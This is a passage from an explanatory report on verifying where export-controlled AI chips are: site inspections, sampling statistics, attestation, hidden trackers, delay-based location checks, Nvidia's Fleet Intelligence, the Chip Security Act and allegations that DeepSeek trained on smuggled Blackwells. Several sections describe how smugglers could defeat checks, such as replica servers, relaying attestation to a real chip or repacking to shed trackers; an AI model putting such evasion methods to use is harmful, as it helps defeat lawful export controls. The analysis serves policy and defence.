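1. Before the visit, the company submits its export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors and provides their credentials.
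2. On arrival, the inspectors compare the people in front of them with that list. A call to the law firm in advance could have exposed a false assistant.
3. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. They compare them with the records and with the site's equipment-management database.
4. They look for signs that someone has moved or altered a label, and test the equipment to make sure that it works.
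5. They take photographs that record the time and place, and store them with the site's inventory records in a BIS database.
6. They write a report on any discrepancies and the company's explanations, which BIS can use when the company next applies for a licence.

The list of serial numbers has to come from a source other than the company under inspection, which could otherwise list only the chips it still has. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these record what a company has received over the years, not what it should have now. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending BIS's record-keeping rules to cover inventories.

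They allow for visits with or without notice. A surprise visit would have left no time to move stickers the evening before, but asking for consent tends to give notice, and the replicas from August were already available.

An inspector can also identify a powered-on chip by attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key into each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's record. A replica has no key, so it can't produce a valid signature, and replaying an earlier reply fails because the inspector uses a new random number every time. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking serial numbers first and using attestation to confirm the result, because attestation takes more time and equipment.

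A replica with a network connection can pass attestation. A computer inside it could send the inspector's number to the real chip in Shenzhen and return the genuine signature within a fraction of a second. (Timing such replies can also help estimate where a chip is.) The inspector therefore has to disconnect the server from every network, including wireless ones, and connect to it directly. The inspector also needs electricity, and a warehouse full of boxes may not have enough.

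Video inspection is cheaper than a visit in person but easier to manipulate. Avellar and Grunewald would let an auditor direct a live video tour of the site remotely, telling staff which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code on camera. The auditor would then choose what to film, whereas the people under inspection made that choice for the photographs and videos that Sun allegedly supplied in August. But a replica looks the same on live video as in a recording. Avellar and Grunewald also worry that AI could generate a false live picture, and they rate the method's effectiveness as medium, compared with high for a visit in person.

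### Asking for a chip back

Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a registry of serial numbers and owners, pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them in within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. The owner would send each chip by an established courier to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and send it back. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime.

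No American official has to enter the data centre, and the owner cannot tell which chips BIS will ask for next. The embassy staff can also examine a returned chip more carefully than an inspector can in a crowded server hall. With suitable equipment, they could run the attestation in their own test server, where the chip cannot contact a real one elsewhere.

Each post would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise both replicas and genuine but less valuable chips that carry another chip's serial number. The scheme would also need the host government's tolerance and a licence condition, or some other rule, that obliges the owner to comply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

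A smuggler might still be able to meet the deadline for one chip. Singapore is about four hours by air from southern China, so someone could remove the chip from a rack in Shenzhen and carry it to Singapore within a day. The smuggler would then have to send it from there by the approved courier, so that the tracking record began in Singapore. Doing this for 50 chips on the same day, each with its own serial number, would be much harder, so requesting chips in batches would be a better test than requesting them one at a time.

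### How many chips to check

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the delivered servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the delivery list. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of naming a server that is still there. The chance that all *n* are there is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the servers are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951). The size of the site hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 servers as for the 2,107 in Super Micro's audit.

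The inspector must choose servers from the list rather than from the racks. Scanning whatever is in the racks will turn up only valid numbers, because the missing servers aren't there to be scanned. The company should not learn which numbers were chosen until the inspector asks to see those servers.

The sum changes if the company fills the gaps with replicas. A check now succeeds only if the inspector picks a missing server and also recognises the replica in its place. If *d* is the chance of recognising a replica, the chance of finding at least one is

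1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose a replica passes nine checks in ten, so that *d* is 0.1. With 5% of the servers missing, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding a fake, and the inspector needs 598 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector reads only labels that the company can move, *d* is zero, and so is the chance of finding a fake, even if the inspector checks every server on the site.

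| Share of servers missing | Checks needed if no replica passes | Checks needed if a replica passes nine times in ten | Checks needed if only movable labels count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 | No number is enough |
| 5% | 59 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 20% | 14 | 149 | No number is enough |
| 100% | 1 | 29 | No number is enough |

The numbers for imperfect tests are optimistic, because they hold only if each look at a replica is an independent chance to spot it. Replicas from the same workshop look alike, so an inspector who misses the first will probably miss the rest. If there is a one in ten chance that the inspector knows what to look for, even 598 checks will find the fraud less than 10% of the time. It would be better to use the extra hours for a stronger test of fewer servers.

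The Super Micro case shows how much the type of test matters. If all the servers in the warehouse were replicas, as prosecutors appear to allege, a single attestation would have exposed the fraud, which the count of 2,107 did not. Large thefts are generally easy to find with a sound test. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China, according to EconoTimes. A perfect test of three servers picked at random from a list of those 130 would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one missing.

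Small gaps are harder to detect. Five per cent of 2,107 servers is about 105, or 840 GPUs. If these were H100s, they would exceed the November 2026 computing power threshold. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the 758 chips needed to exceed that threshold are 0.76% of the total, and an inspector would need 394 perfect checks for a 95% chance of noticing they were missing.

### The value of a clean report

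A clean report from a label check can show that a company exists, has a warehouse and holds boxes of roughly the right number and size. This is somewhat useful if the company is careless or unprepared, but almost useless against people who have built replicas. The report can even do harm, because it gives BIS and the supplier a reason to approve the next shipment.

A clean report is stronger evidence if the inspectors turned the servers on and did more than check for lights and fan noise. A forger could put an old computer inside a replica and program it to display the name of an H100. If the inspectors run their own program and measure its speed, the forger needs chips about as powerful as the missing ones, which removes most of the profit from the fraud. Even then, the inspectors have shown only that fast chips are present, and these may be other chips borrowed for the day.

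Attestation of the chips on the delivery list removes that doubt for every chip in the sample. If 5% or more of the chips had been missing that day, the chance of 59 clean checks would have been at most about 5%. But if unpacking, connecting and starting a boxed server takes half an hour, one team needs nearly 30 hours to check 59 of them, and BIS's travelling teams usually have only an hour or two at a site. A team could test three servers on each visit and still have an 87.5% chance of exposing a warehouse in which half the servers were fake.

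If an owner returns every requested chip on time, BIS learns that those chips were within a day or two's reach on dates the owner could not predict. Requests spread over a year can therefore show more about whether chips have stayed than a single visit can. But honest owners will sometimes miss the deadline. If couriers delay 2% of parcels, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 59 will be late. BIS would therefore have to follow up a late chip with questions or a visit before treating the owner as a smuggler.

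## Hidden trackers and disclosed location checks

When an owner sends a chip to an embassy on request, its arrival shows that it was within a day or two's travel. BIS also wants to know where chips are at other times, including on the way from the factory. American investigators have secretly put trackers in some shipments. Nvidia, several researchers and many members of Congress now favour a disclosed method, in which installed chips help confirm their own location.

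### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* revealed in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice said it was limited to selected shipments under investigation that authorities considered at high risk of diversion to China. BIS typically takes part, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, which looks into cross-border crime, may join.

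Five people who worked in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone.

Almost all of this comes from people Reuters did not name. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. The reporters could not find out how often investigators had used trackers on chips or when they began. But an affidavit in a smuggling case describes one conspirator telling another to look carefully for a tracker on servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. This confirms that smugglers expected trackers, though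 not that those servers had any.

Agents sometimes install a tracker with administrative approval and sometimes with a judge's warrant, according to one of the sources. A warrant makes it easier to use the location data as evidence in a criminal trial. If the manufacturer is not a suspect, agents may ask for its consent, but they can also install the tracker without telling it.

US authorities have hidden trackers in export-controlled shipments for decades. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. The crate held export-controlled equipment shipped by Hughes Aircraft, an American aerospace company. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that police could follow a radio beeper along public roads without a warrant (*Knotts*, 1983) but needed one to monitor a beeper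 inside a private home (*Karo*, 1984). Servers pass through private warehouses as well as along public roads, so investigators have good reason to get a warrant even when they may not need one.

### What the route of a crate shows

Commercial cargo trackers usually get their position from satellites or nearby phone masts and report it over a mobile network. Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers for a data centre in Johor, and a tracker reports from a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur, then from Hong Kong and finally from Shenzhen. An inspector in Johor could have found only that the servers were missing. The tracker shows where and when the servers moved and which warehouses they passed through, so investigators know whose leases, customs papers and phone records to look for.

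A tracker gives the location of whatever it is attached to, which may no longer be the chips. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. A tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind, and investigators could have concluded that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. A device inside a server survives repacking, but the metal case can weaken its signal. If a tracker stops reporting, investigators can't tell whether its battery died, it lost its connection or somebody found it.

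Even a tracker that works perfectly doesn't show whether the chips are running or who is using them.

Trackers also make extra work for smugglers. Two resellers based in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. If a thorough search takes half an hour, 100 servers take 50 hours. At $300,000 a server, that shipment is worth $30 million, so the extra work would hardly deter smugglers. Missing a tracker is a more serious risk, because that one device could lead investigators to the whole network.

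### Locating a chip by the time of its reply

The open method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification. It adds a clock to attestation, the signed reply that would let an inspector recognise a replica:

1. A "landmark server", whose position is known, asks the chip for a signed reply and starts a clock.
2. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and confirms which chip signed it.
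3. The server uses the elapsed time to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km of the server. Every millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the limit.

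The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. The chip also needs time to sign, and if that takes 2 milliseconds, a chip in the next room could appear to be up to 200 km away unless the server can reliably subtract that time. A fast reply still shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a nearby chip too.

How useful the limit is depends on where the landmark server is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip may be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but it isn't in Shenzhen. If the server is in Hanoi, though, a 5-millisecond reply could come from up to 500 km away, a range that includes the Chinese city of Nanning. The border is only about 140 km from Hanoi, so the reply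 would have to arrive in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

Several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within all of their circles, but the method is still much too coarse to identify a building. Tim Fist, a former engineer, expected it to show which country a chip was in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That would show that a chip had not gone to China, but not that it was still in the data centre named on its licence. People who control parts of the network or the landmark servers can interfere with the measurement, so it needs supporting evidence.

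As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the check works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network. It therefore misses diversion in transit, which is when a tracker is most useful. Servers stored in a warehouse don't respond either, whether they are genuine, fake or awaiting a power connection.

Once the chips are installed, disclosed location checks have large advantages over hidden trackers because they can cover every chip, repeat the measurement daily and show that a chip was switched on when it replied. But, like a count of serial numbers, they cannot identify remote users.

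Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, would cost less than $1 million to develop and that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the possible methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). It judged them by whether outsiders could verify the result, how accurate and secure they were, and how easily officials could repeat them. CSET preferred ping-based checks, with physical inspections to investigate leads, and considered such checks more robust than inventory software, video inspections or sending chips in by mail. But it warned that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention.

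CSET also recommended that one body keep a record of where every chip should be, even after resale. Without that record, the landmark server can be used to locate a chip in Thailand but not to determine whether it is allowed there. To avoid conflicts of interest, the researchers wanted a BIS-certified third party to run the servers.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia took a more limited approach. In December 2025 it described a service, later named Fleet Intelligence, that would help data centres monitor their GPUs. Customers can choose to install a program on their servers that sends information to an online dashboard. Nvidia said the program could only read data, not change how a GPU worked. It also denied that its GPUs contained hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

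The public description dealt mainly with power use, overheating and faulty parts. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature for estimating chips' locations. Avellar and Grunewald state that the feature relies on communication delays with Nvidia-run servers.

The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. It supports Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia offers attestation only for the two newer generations, so an H100 can appear on the dashboard, but the service can't confirm its identity with a signature from the chip. This is a serious gap, because operators abroad already have large numbers of Hopper chips.

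The program also records how heavily a customer uses its GPUs and how much power they draw, which could help an auditor check an operator's claim that hundreds of unrented chips were idle. But the customer manages the data, so the auditor would also want an independent power reading.

The service was voluntary at first. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to take part. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

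On 30 November, with congressional hearings about to begin, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use the service to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue its own visits to customers. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about a fifth of what the UAE alone might import in a year.

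The announcement did not give enough detail to show how strict the requirement is. Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that fail to comply. Nvidia can refuse to sell them more chips, but that threat would do little to deter a front company that has already bought all it wants.

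### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, proposed that regulators track whether exported chips were where their licences allowed and prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, concentrates on tracking. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

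Members introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The wording had become more flexible by then. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's 2026 text, as quoted in Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calls for one that can reliably verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement, and could choose ping-based checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site.

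Rehman, a blogger who does not claim legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company might have time to prepare for an audit. Commerce could address this by requiring audits on short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and described its tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, in effect, that of course the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

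Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answered that nobody could supply such proof without first deploying the technology widely. That is a fair reply, but a prototype on a few H100s cannot show how many false alarms hundreds of thousands of chips on unreliable networks would produce. CSET suggested a middle course, in which companies would test different methods before BIS decided whether to prescribe one.

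The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated it at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed the day before. She cited unnamed people, and the final text was not yet public. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have each year for half a century, and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said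 Trump would have to accept almost anything in the package because he wanted its military funding.

According to Eastland, the bill would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Fleet Intelligence might therefore satisfy the law for some customers. CSET rated inventory tools as less robust than ping-based checks, so the law's strength will depend heavily on which method Commerce accepts.

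Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require a licence for operating advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would give officials much more control over smuggled chips, but foreign buyers would also depend on American permission to use chips they had already paid for.

### China's complaint about backdoors

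China's cyberspace regulator had already raised this kind of concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to discuss the risk that the company's chips contained "backdoors", or hidden ways to access or control them from outside. Reuters reported that Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had any, and that China had also criticized the American proposals for location tracking.

A location check does not need a backdoor, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. But the buyer has to trust that the chip's firmware does nothing else. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program, which lets customers examine what the program collects but not all the firmware inside a GPU. Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up also gave the Chinese regulator some grounds for concern about future chips, even if Nvidia's denial was accurate for the chips it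 was selling.

The dispute centred on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid it, particularly for government work. Yet in January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report summarized in the Washington Examiner. Reuters described this as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips with support for its own manufacturers.

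Eastland reported that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026. By then it had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. These figures don't show how much the backdoor complaint affected sales, because American licensing and China's policy of buying domestic chips changed at the same time. But Chinese buyers did not generally abandon Nvidia. The resellers who searched servers for trackers were still handling the chips, which suggests that they were more worried about being discovered than about the hardware itself.

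### Whether secret devices discredit open ones

Buyers elsewhere may react differently, especially if they have other suppliers. Suppose Nvidia tells a Malaysian data centre that its software does nothing beyond what the published code shows, and a technician then finds an undisclosed government tracker inside one of the centre's Dell servers. Although the tracker has nothing to do with Nvidia's software, the operator may doubt the next assurance, refuse to enrol or ask its government to restrict American inspections.

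The manufacturer cannot easily repair that trust. American agents can install a tracker without telling Dell, so the company may be honest when it says it knows of no such programme, but its assurance cannot rule out a device that agents added after the server left the factory. An operation aimed at smugglers therefore also leaves honest customers unsure whether their servers contain trackers.

Defenders of secret trackers can argue that smugglers would disable any device the government disclosed. Smugglers already open servers to look for suspected trackers, and would find them much faster if an official told them where to look. Investigators also use the trackers on selected shipments, so an ordinary data centre is unlikely to receive one.

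That answer is strong for devices hidden in a crate, which have to go unnoticed to work, but weaker for location checks. If a smuggler removes the program or disconnects the chip, the chip stops replying, and the missing reply can prompt an investigation. This works only if someone knows which chips should reply and the owner has agreed to keep them connected. If the program is optional, a missing reply might mean only that the operator uninstalled it.

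Chips that have not been diverted also stop responding during repairs or network failures. BIS would need to give operators time to explain an outage, then visit the site if the explanation was poor. By then, the missing chips could be in another country, and their last response to a location check would show only where they had been. A hidden tracker that nobody had found might still show where they went.

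The government could disclose that it uses hidden trackers without revealing where each one is. It could publish rules on who approves trackers, how long agents may monitor them and what they may record, much as police publish rules for wiretaps without naming their targets. Honest buyers would then know that the trackers did not read their data, while smugglers would learn little beyond what they already knew from searching the boxes.

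## DeepSeek: claims about chips where no inspector can go

A hidden tracker may follow a smuggled server into China, but American officials cannot then ask to see it. Visits in China depend on an End-User Statement, which nobody requests for smuggled goods. Claims about smuggled chips in China therefore rest on secret intelligence, anonymous informants and whatever the users of the chips publish.

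The most prominent of these claims concern DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou whose low-cost models rivalled some of the best American ones in January 2025. US officials and journalists have accused it of training a later model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. US rules bar the export of these chips to China without a licence.

### Six informants and an unnamed official

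A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The official did not claim that the attempt had worked.

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, went further. It reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells, and cited six people with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* add details of the alleged route:

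1. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought the servers legally.
2. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them there.
3. After the sites had passed an inspection by server companies, dealers took the servers apart and brought the pieces through customs under false pretences.
4. The servers were back together and running in Chinese data centres soon afterwards.

In the Super Micro case, an auditor allegedly relied on pictures of replicas, whereas here the engineers would have tested genuine chips, and even attestation would have confirmed that they were genuine. Only a later visit or an ongoing location check could have revealed that the servers were gone.

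Nvidia replied that it hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips" about such "phantom data centers", according to Gizmodo. It called the smuggling far-fetched but said it pursued every tip. This is narrower than a denial that DeepSeek had Blackwells, because Nvidia said only that it knew of no evidence for data centres built to deceive it.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The chips were "likely" in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American hardware before releasing the model, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

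Reuters treated the statement as confirmation by the US government. Outsiders cannot tell how much it added to the December report. The official may have seen satellite pictures and intercepted messages, or may have heard the same story from the report's own sources. The statement also came while Washington was arguing over whether to let China buy H200s, which is a reason for some caution. Chris McGuire, who had worked on President Biden's National Security Council, cited the news as proof that exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous.

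Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the Chinese side was not aware of the circumstances. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticized American export controls in general. None of them denied that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips.

### A trace in the published weights

DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April 2026 in two versions, Flash and Pro. Anyone can download their weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small non-profit group, looked for signs of the hardware in the weights. He published the result on 12 November 2026 as Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

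Before training begins, software fills the weights with random-looking values. According to Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, an algorithm called Philox calculates these values from a starting number, the seed. The GPU divides the calculation among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects which weight gets which value. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the original values.

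DePue's group worked roughly like this:

1. They recovered the traces from the published weights.
2. They chose a seed and a hardware layout, and generated the values that this combination would have produced.
3. They measured how closely these values matched the traces.
4. They repeated the comparison across about 6 trillion combinations and looked for one that stood out.

A search this large will produce some impressive matches by luck. With *N* unrelated comparisons, the best chance match lies about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average. For 6 trillion that gives

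√(2 × 29.4) ≈ 7.7,

close to the group's own figure of about 8. The strongest matches for the six suspect models, from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies, ranged from 49 to 1,385. The group also tested 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method gave the right answer each time.

V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, the GB200 or GB300. Specially configured AMD chips could in principle leave the same pattern, but the group ruled them out for V4-Flash and considered them very unlikely for V4-Pro. If DeepSeek tried to remove signs of American hardware, it missed this pattern. The group published the study itself, but the weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the search.

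Strictly, the pattern identifies only the chips that produced the starting values. DeepSeek could have trained on others, though it would have had little reason to. The pattern also doesn't show where the chips were. DeepSeek may have rented them abroad, which appeared to be legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. BIS published its rule on remote access a week after the study. Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwells through subsidiaries outside China. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this gap worried US officials in June 2026.

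The alleged smuggling route fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. According to The Decoder, the alleged smugglers preferred eight-chip servers, and the B200 and B300 come in these. GB200s and GB300s usually come in liquid-cooled racks of 72, which are much harder to take apart and rebuild. Smugglers may have moved racks too, or DeepSeek may have used smuggled chips for one version and rented chips for the other.

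The group also estimated how many chips each version needed:

GPUs = 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (operations per second per GPU × 0.35 × seconds of training)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, or piece of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and the group assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. For DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, the method gives 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. The best estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro. Together, these estimates are close to the "several thousand" in the December report. But the full range for V4-Pro alone is 750 to 6,000, and the researchers say they are not confident in these numbers, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell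 Chips* (2026).

| Claim | Who made it | Published evidence | Standing after the November study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4 | The Information's informants, the US official | Pattern in the weights | Strong support |
| It used several thousand | The Information's informants | Estimate from the size of the models | Plausible |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | The US official | None | Unconfirmed |
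| Smugglers dismantled servers abroad and took them to China | The Information's informants | None | Unconfirmed, and Nvidia doubts it |

A similar case makes the American intelligence look somewhat more reliable. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes him saying it had "likely" used them to train its models. Four months later DePue's group found the GB200 or GB300 pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kratsios had been right about the kind of chip, but the pattern doesn't show whether Moonshot trained K3 in China or in Thailand.

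### What secret sources could show about a site in Inner Mongolia

A satellite can photograph the site's buildings, substation, backup generators and cooling plant. Analysts can date the construction from a series of pictures and use infrared to judge whether the cooling plant is working. They can also use the size of the power supply to estimate how many chips the site could run.

This is better for ruling out a claim than for proving one. Suppose DeepSeek kept 2,500 GB300s there. They would fill 35 racks, which at roughly 130 kilowatts each would draw about 4.6 megawatts before cooling. If the whole site had a two-megawatt supply, the claim would be wrong. If it had 50 megawatts, it could easily power the racks, but it could also power Huawei's chips, older Nvidia chips that China imported legally, or ordinary web servers, and satellites couldn't identify which were under the roof.

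Intercepted messages are better evidence of ownership and intent. A broker's order might give the type and number of chips, the price and the delivery address, and bank records could link the payment to a parent company. Messages between engineers might mention which model they were training. But an intercept shows only what people told each other, and brokers exaggerate their stock to win customers. Chinese sellers have also relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

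A technician inside the building could count the servers and photograph their serial numbers. Officials could compare those numbers with Nvidia's sales records, which might identify the first buyer and so where the servers left the legal trade. An engineer might know what the servers were for. But a source who is paid for secrets has a reason to embellish them, and many sources repeat what they have heard from colleagues. Sources also risk long prison terms and, in some cases, the death penalty for espionage in China.

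Access to DeepSeek's network would come closest to showing what the chips are used for. System software on a GPU server reports the type of chip, and an intruder who could read the job logs, the programs and their training data might identify the AI model being trained. The chips' location would be less certain, because an engineer in Hangzhou can log in to a cluster in Malaysia as easily as to one in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek could also keep the cluster off the internet, which would make it harder to break into.

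Officials who combine these sources must check that they are independent. If an engineer boasts to a broker and the broker repeats the boast by phone, a report from the engineer and an intercept of the call amount to one piece of evidence. The official's use of "likely" about Inner Mongolia suggests that the government inferred the location from incomplete evidence, but its reasoning is still secret.

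### How many chips reach China

DeepSeek's alleged cluster would be a small part of the smuggling trade, whose size nobody knows. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies bought small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, bought large quantities from manufacturers and sent some of the chips on to China.

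CNAS based the assumptions on known cases and press reports. As a further check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for separate cards averaged about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warned that this data was patchy and probably unreliable.

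Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, made a later estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median for all smuggling through the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), or about a third of China's total AI computing power. The 90% range was 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

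Epoch AI estimated this number from both ends of the trade. For the export side, it added up allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced that total to allow for errors and for chips that never arrived, and divided the result by the share of smuggling it thought had become known. The allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for 252,000 of the 282,000. Neither allegation had been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate.

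The share that comes to light matters even more. Epoch AI's median was 25%, which it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The total would be

150,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 190,000 if most smuggling comes to light, and

150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1,500,000 if very little does.

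For the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that, for most of the period, each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total because some buyers probably arrange their own smuggling.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
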